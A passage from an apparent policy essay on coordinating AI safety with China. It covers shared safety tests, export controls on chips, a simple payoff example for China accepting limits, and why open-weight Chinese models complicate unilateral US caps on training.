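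These steps are useful even though they don't limit anything. Shared tests could help the two governments agree on where the danger begins, which the students in the experiment needed to know. An incident channel could also stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

Export controls make a stronger deal harder to reach. The United States tightened its limits on chip sales to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected the new limits to strain relations. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the controls. He opposes a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

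US controls on chip exports slow Chinese developers, but they give China no reason to join an agreement if they stay in place whatever China does. Suppose China loses 6 by accepting a limit and gains 10 from access to chips. It would gain 4 overall by accepting the limit in return for chips, but would lose 6 if the controls stayed either way. The United States could offer something else, such as lower tariffs or matching limits on its own companies, or it could relax the controls only for chips in data centres that both sides inspect.

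Without China, American regulators would also have to deal with Chinese models that anyone can download. An American tax or cap on training wouldn't apply to models trained in China, and American companies could still run them. If the United States froze its developers at their present level, Chinese models might catch up in roughly seven months to a year, and customers who wanted something better could then switch to them. The government could ban the foreign models, but it would struggle to find copies on private computers. An agreement with China would therefore have to cover the publication of weights as well as training. Miotti's treaty does this by banning the transfer of any model above its limit.
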